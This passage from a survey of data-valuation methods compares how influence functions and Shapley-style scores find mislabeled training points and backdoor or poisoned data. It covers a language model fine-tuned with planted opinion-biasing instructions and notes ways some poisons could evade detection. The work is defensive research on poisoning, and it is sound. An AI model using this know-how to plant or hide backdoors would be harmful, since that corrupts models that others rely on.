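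Jørgensen and colleagues then tried a more realistic problem with CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. They changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. The network had 11 million parameters, so they computed the Hessian for its last layer only. The mislabeled scans again tended to have higher influence scores than the rest.

For language models, the choice of Hessian approximation makes a large difference. In *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025) fine-tuned the 2019 language model RoBERTa on four text-classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark with 20% of the labels flipped. They used two sizes of fine-tuning for each task, giving eight settings. LiSSA, a common iterative approximation of the inverse Hessian, was the worst at finding the flipped labels in all eight. Leaving the Hessian out worked better, and compressing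 the gradients so that a much smaller Hessian could replace the full one worked better still. When an influence function fails to find wrong labels, the approximation may be the cause.

*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, from May 2026, appears to compare gradient-based influence with Shapley methods on the same flipped labels, using 12 datasets with 5% of the labels flipped. Its published F1-scores average 0.33 for soft-label KNN-Shapley, 0.30 for the influence function, 0.25 for Beta Shapley, 0.10 for leave-one-out and 0.05 for random scores.

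These numbers have two problems. The paper describes its influence function as gradient-based but takes the code from OpenDataVal, where the method of that name is the retraining estimate, so it is unclear which of the two produced the scores. The published recall figures are also about twice the precision figures, but the two must be equal if, as the paper states, the number of flagged points equals the number of flipped ones. This second problem seems to affect every method alike, so the ranking may still hold. But these results and the other experiments don't show whether gradient-based influence or a Shapley value finds more wrong labels.

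### Mislabeled points and harmful points

The flipped-label test counts every wrong label equally. The same nearest-neighbor study distinguishes finding wrong labels from finding the points whose correction would most improve the model, and compares two kinds of utility to do so. A hard-label utility is 1 if the classifier predicts the right label for a validation example and 0 otherwise. The soft-label utility, used in KNN-Shapley, is the share of the example's nearest neighbors that have the right label.

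Suppose K is 5, and the five nearest neighbors of a validation example include one mislabeled point and four with the right label, so the right label wins the vote. If we remove the mislabeled point and a correctly labeled one takes its place, the soft-label utility rises from 0.8 to 1, but the hard-label utility stays at 1. A soft-label score therefore counts the mislabeled point as harmful here, while a hard-label score does so only for subsets in which that point changes the outcome of the vote.

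As a result, hard-label scores find fewer of the flipped labels. Across the 12 datasets, the unweighted hard-label Shapley value averages 0.20 and the hard-label Banzhaf value 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the soft-label Shapley value. The choice of utility makes more difference than the choice between Shapley and Banzhaf weights.

The scores ranked differently in a second experiment, which flipped the labels of the lowest-valued points and measured the accuracy of the nearest-neighbor classifier. With soft-label values, the first few flips often left accuracy unchanged, even though many of them corrected real errors. With hard-label values, accuracy rose significantly. An expert who uses soft-label values to choose which labels to check could therefore spend much of the time on errors that barely affect the model.

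The gain from hard-label values may not carry over to new data. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* describes one test set per dataset, apparently used both to value the points and to measure the improvement. Some of the flipped points also had correct labels to begin with, and making those labels wrong may raise accuracy only on that test set.

Other studies also found that a score that is better at finding mislabeled points can be worse at identifying which points help or hurt the model. In Kwon and Zou's experiments, Beta(16,1) found more flipped labels than Data Shapley, but deleting the points with the lowest Data Shapley values improved the model slightly more than deleting those with the lowest Beta(16,1) values. Kwon and Zou attribute this to deletion starting from the full dataset, where contributions to large subsets matter. Data-OOB,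 the best detector in OpenDataVal, was poor at identifying the most helpful points, and removing its highest-valued points often hurt accuracy less than removing random points.

In a separate experiment, Wang and Jia used the scores to set weights for how often each point should appear in training. On the Fraud dataset, where Data Shapley had found the most flipped labels, its weights gave 89.9% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for equal weights and 92.3% for Data Banzhaf's weights.

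Points can also be harmful for reasons other than their labels. Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 pictures of seven kinds of skin lesion through Google image search and used them to train a classifier for images taken by specialists with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. They expected some of the web pictures to be mislabeled and some to be irrelevant, low-quality or taken with an ordinary camera. They computed Shapley values using specialist images as the validation set, deleted the pictures with negative values and gave more weight to the most valuable of the rest. Accuracy on 400 other specialist images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from deleting pictures. It is also unclear how many of the deleted pictures had wrong labels.

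## When do these scores miss or misjudge bad data?

Most of the scores above depend on bad points lowering accuracy on ordinary validation examples. Mislabeled points usually do this, but a deliberate attack may not. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) notes that targeted attacks need very few poisoned points and barely change the overall test error. In a backdoor attack, for example, the poisoned points train the model to give a chosen answer whenever an input carries a trigger, such as a small square in an image. Clean validation images carry no trigger, so models with and without the backdoor can be equally accurate on them. The poisoned points then have values near zero, like many harmless points.

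### Backdoors and clean validation data

Jia, Wu and colleagues ran into this problem in *Scalability vs. Utility* (2021) when they tried to find watermarks. A watermark is a set of training examples that a model's owner adds so that the model gives distinctive answers to certain inputs, which can prove ownership. It works like a backdoor but has a legitimate purpose. The model was a logistic regression trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, and 10% of the images were watermarks.

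Jia and colleagues expected watermarks to score low because they contribute little to predictions on normal images. But normal training images also scored low on some validation images, so averaging scores over the whole validation set did not separate the two groups well. They then scored each training image by its highest KNN-Shapley value on any single validation image. Suppose a normal image of a 3 has a value of 0.1 on a validation image of a 3 and −0.1 on an 8 that resembles it, while a watermark has a value of 0 on both. Both training images average 0, but the normal image's maximum is 0.1 and the watermark's is 0. Checking images from the lowest maximum upwards found the watermarks faster than any other method in the test, including Truncated Monte Carlo and ordinary KNN-Shapley.

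A low maximum score shows only that a training point helps little with anything in the validation set. A clean image of a rare kind would also have a low maximum if the validation set contained nothing like it.

### LAVA's tests on poisoned images

In *LAVA*, Just, Kang and colleagues (2023) compared their own distance-based score, LAVA, which OpenDataVal also tested, with influence functions, KNN-Shapley and two versions of TracIn on larger datasets. One version of TracIn measured influence on validation examples, and the other measured self-influence. They left out Truncated Monte Carlo and Gradient Shapley, which were too slow at this scale. Every method had 10,000 clean validation examples and no example of the attack.

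| Attack | Poisoned images | LAVA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square trigger on CIFAR-10 photographs, relabeled "airplane" | 2,500 (5%) | at least 80% found in the first 20% of images | TracIn on validation examples, also far ahead of the rest |
| Cartoon cat blended into traffic signs, relabeled | 1,764 (5%) | all found in the first 5,000 images | KNN-Shapley, all found in about 11,000 |
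| One photograph of a cat blended into images of frogs, labels unchanged | 50 (0.1%) | 80% found in the first 11,000 images | 80% found in roughly 27,500 |

So clean validation data was enough to find many of the backdoored images, probably because the attacker had relabeled them. A truck with a small square and the label "airplane" is also a mislabeled truck. The square may barely affect a nearest-neighbor classifier, and TracIn includes the early part of training, before the network has learned the trigger. The attack on the frogs doesn't change the labels, and every method had to go through a large part of the dataset to find the poisoned images. LAVA had to remove about 11,000 images, nearly all of them clean, to catch 40 of the 50 poisoned ones.

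Finding many poisoned images also did not guarantee that the attack stopped. Just and colleagues removed the images that each method scored lowest, then retrained the network. Removing images by LAVA's scores soon weakened the square-trigger backdoor, while using the other methods' scores began to weaken it only after more than 13,000 of the 50,000 images had been removed.

LAVA's developers ran these tests themselves, and they warn that some existing poisons could evade LAVA by manipulating how similar the poisoned data is to clean data. They also report that LAVA was the best method for finding wrong labels, but in OpenDataVal it did no better than random. OpenDataVal used only 100 validation points, which may explain part of the difference. In the developers' tests on wrong labels, 5,000 validation images worked almost as well as 10,000, but with 2,000 or fewer the detection rate fell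 by more than half.

### When the defender has an example of the attack

If a defender already has an input on which the model misbehaves, they can apply influence functions or TracIn to the loss on that input, paired with the attacker's chosen label, instead of the validation loss. Training points that lower this loss support the bad behavior, so the suspects are now the points with the highest scores.

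For the Shapley family, the defender changes the utility to accuracy on triggered inputs with their correct labels, which gives poisoned points negative values. With KNN-Shapley, this takes one more sort of the training data per triggered input. With Data Banzhaf, the defender can test the already trained models on the triggered inputs if those models are still available. The same applies to Truncated Monte Carlo, but it stops adding points in each random order once clean accuracy levels off, which may happen before the backdoor appears.

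The weights matter here too. In a constructed example, 50 interchangeable poisoned points create a backdoor, clean points have no effect on it, and the utility falls from 1 to 0 once a subset contains enough poisoned points. Each poisoned point then has one of these values:

| Score | One poisoned point is enough | 25 of the 50 are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Data Banzhaf | almost 0 | −0.11 |
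| Beta(16,1) | −0.25 | almost 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out misses the poisoned points in both cases because the other 49 keep the backdoor working. When one poisoned point is enough for the backdoor to work, Data Banzhaf gives each a score close to zero, since a random half of the data nearly always contains another. In both cases, the Shapley value divides the whole loss of 1 equally among the 50 poisoned points, so each gets −0.02. If the values were exact, this small score would stand out from the clean points' zeros, but sampling noise could hide it.

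Influence functions avoid exact zeros but have a related weakness, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call the low-loss penalty. A training point's score is proportional to the size of its gradient, which is small once the model predicts the point's label confidently. In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the given label. This factor is 0.001 for a poisoned point with p = 0.999 and 0.4 for a clean point with p = 0.6, so the clean point can score higher even if the poisoned one is far more relevant to the attack.

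Hammoudeh and Lowd showed that standard influence estimators can miss influential training data even without an attacker. They trained a classifier to separate frogs from a mixed class of airplanes and handwritten zeros, with only 150 zeros among about 10,000 training images. When the model classified a new zero, the estimators consistently failed to rank the training zeros as highly influential. Hammoudeh and Lowd then renormalized the scores to use only the direction of each gradient, not its size. This improved the ranking's area under the precision-recall curve by up to 25 times. In their tests on real attacks, the best renormalized score often found every poisoned point without flagging any clean ones.

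Their method can also look for the target of an attack when the defender doesn't know it. An attacker who can add only a few training points needs each one to have a strong effect, so a targeted input tends to have unusually many highly influential training points.

Ordinary influence functions ignore how the Hessian changes when a point leaves the training set. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) accounts for this change, which matters most when a model has many parameters relative to its training data. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate the effect of removing a poisoned image, and the rescaled version came much closer, but Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect it to be a secure general defense against poisoning.

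*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that scores change between training runs. Its method records gradient products throughout training for batches with and without a given point, then measures how easily the two distributions can be told apart. The researchers tested it on a language model fine-tuned on data that included a few instructions written to bias the model's opinions. Given test questions that revealed the bias, f-INE ranked more of the poisoned instructions near the top than a variant of TracIn did, and its scores varied less between runs.

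### Why individual scores may not identify the better dataset

Cleaning data means choosing one training set over another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that Shapley values alone can be no better than guessing for this choice. Suppose someone knows the Shapley value of every point, but nothing else about the utility, and must decide which of two subsets has the higher utility. Any decision rule has a worst-case probability of being correct over the utilities for which the first subset is worse, and another over all other utilities. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

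This happens because Shapley values discard most of the information in the utility function. With 20 points, they reduce the utilities of about a million subsets to 20 numbers, so very different utility functions can have the same Shapley values. Wang and colleagues give an example with three data owners and a validation set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C. In the first case, each owner has data from a different source. In the second, owners 1 and 2 both have data from A and B, and owner 3 has data from C.

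| Training data from | Utility, first case | Utility, second case |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Owner 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Owner 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Owners 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Owners 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Owners 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases, so you can't tell the cases apart from these values. In the first case, any two owners are equally good. In the second, owners 1 and 3 together reach a utility of 1, while owners 1 and 2 reach only 2/3 because their data overlaps.

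Wang and colleagues extend the result to leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value. In this example, the Banzhaf values are also 1/3 for everyone in both cases. But the leave-one-out values differ, at 0, 0 and 1/3 in the second case, because choosing two of three owners means leaving one out. By definition, leave-one-out correctly ranks datasets that each lack a single point, so the extension can apply only to other comparisons.

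The theorem is about the worst case over every possible utility, and real utilities are less arbitrary. The same paper gives a condition under which the Shapley value works. Suppose that swapping a bad point i for a clean point j never lowers the utility, whatever other points S are in the training set:

U(S ∪ {i}) ≤ U(S ∪ {j})

The difference φⱼ − φᵢ is a weighted average of U(S ∪ {j}) − U(S ∪ {i}) over all such subsets, so it can't be negative. Then no bad point ranks above a clean one, and if there are k clean points, they form the best training set of size k. The same argument works for every semivalue, so it isn't a reason to prefer Shapley weights.

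These scores often find wrong labels but can fail to select the best data from a clean dataset, partly because detection only requires the bad points to rank below the clean ones, whereas selection also depends on how the chosen points overlap. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression, the points with the highest Shapley values in a clean dataset did about as well as random subsets, and sometimes worse. When many labels were wrong, the points with the highest values matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets.

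The condition gives little protection against backdoors because it allows ties. If replacing a poisoned point with a clean one leaves accuracy on clean data unchanged, both points can have the same value.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, attribute the selection problem to validation accuracy, which combines many different tasks. Two training points can have equal values even though one helps with cats and the other with trucks. For a single validation example, though, a training point usually either helps or harms, whatever else is in the training set. The researchers therefore compute Shapley values for each validation example separately and combine them with a formula that gives diminishing credit for covering the same example again. A plain average would reproduce the ordinary Shapley values. The maximum used to find the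 watermarks also avoids this averaging.

### The validation set and the cutoff

A low value may also reflect what the validation set contains. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, studied a dataset of climate simulations in which 91.3% of the runs succeeded and the rest crashed. Truncated Monte Carlo and Gradient Shapley gave the crashed runs lower values, though nothing marked them as errors. Accuracy depends mostly on correct predictions for the larger class, so data about the smaller class can appear less useful. Across nine datasets, removing the lowest-valued 20% of points made the classes less balanced in most cases.

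Errors in the validation examples affect the scores too. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the inputs of validation examples and recomputed the KNN-Shapley values. The values moved toward zero, and fewer were positive. Noise changes which training points are closest to a validation example. Near a class boundary, positive and negative contributions then tend to cancel out, while further away the positive contributions become less concentrated.

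If every value shrank by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same, but any fixed cutoff other than zero would flag a different number of points. Here a cutoff of zero would also flag more points, even though the training data had not changed. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that restores the original spread and the original share of positive values, but it needs values from a clean version of the validation set, which a defender with only noisy examples doesn't have. They measured the spread and sign of the values, so their results don't show how many more bad points the noise would hide.

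Zero is a doubtful cutoff for deleting points, even with clean validation data, because a Shapley value averages a point's effect over subsets of all sizes, whereas deletion removes the point from the full training set. Suppose there are three training points, and adding one of them raises accuracy by 0.20 when the set is empty, leaves it unchanged on average when the set holds one other point, and lowers it by 0.05 when the set holds both others. That point's Shapley value is 0.05, but deleting it from the full set raises accuracy by 0.05.

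In *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found that removing training data with positive values can also raise accuracy. They used SST-2, a dataset of short texts labeled as positive or negative in sentiment. They sorted 10,000 training texts by KNN-Shapley value, divided them into 20 equal groups, and removed one group at a time to see whether accuracy rose. Only 1,452 texts had negative values, but another 4,548 with positive values were in the range where removal helped. Removing the texts with negative values raised the nearest-neighbor classifier's accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%, and removing those 4,548 as well raised it to 89.8%.

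Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to very small subsets. The training point farthest from a validation example can affect the prediction only in subsets with fewer than K other points. In the original KNN-Shapley, this point's value is never negative, and the recursion starts from that value, so it contributes to the values of all nearer points. Yang and colleagues propose Calibrated KNN-Shapley, which ignores subsets with fewer than T points. It sets the values of the T farthest points to zero and starts the recursion at the next one. Averaged over nine datasets, their measure of how often a zero cutoff misses harmful points fell from 0.56 to 0.10 with this method, but only to 0.42 with the soft-label correction described earlier.

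This differs from Beta Shapley, which gives small subsets more weight because clean and mislabeled points differ most there. The methods differ because Beta Shapley is designed to rank points correctly, while the calibrated version is designed to make zero a meaningful boundary for deletion. The evidence for that boundary is limited because Yang and colleagues measured harm by group, so a harmful group may contain useful texts. Removing 6,000 of 10,000 texts can also tailor the training set to the examples used for scoring, so a developer would need to confirm any gain on separate data.

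Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that when training data is poisoned, a cutoff that removes too many points lowers accuracy on clean data, while one that removes too few can leave the attack working. A defender who knows the attack's target can retrain after each round of deletions and check whether the model still misclassifies it.
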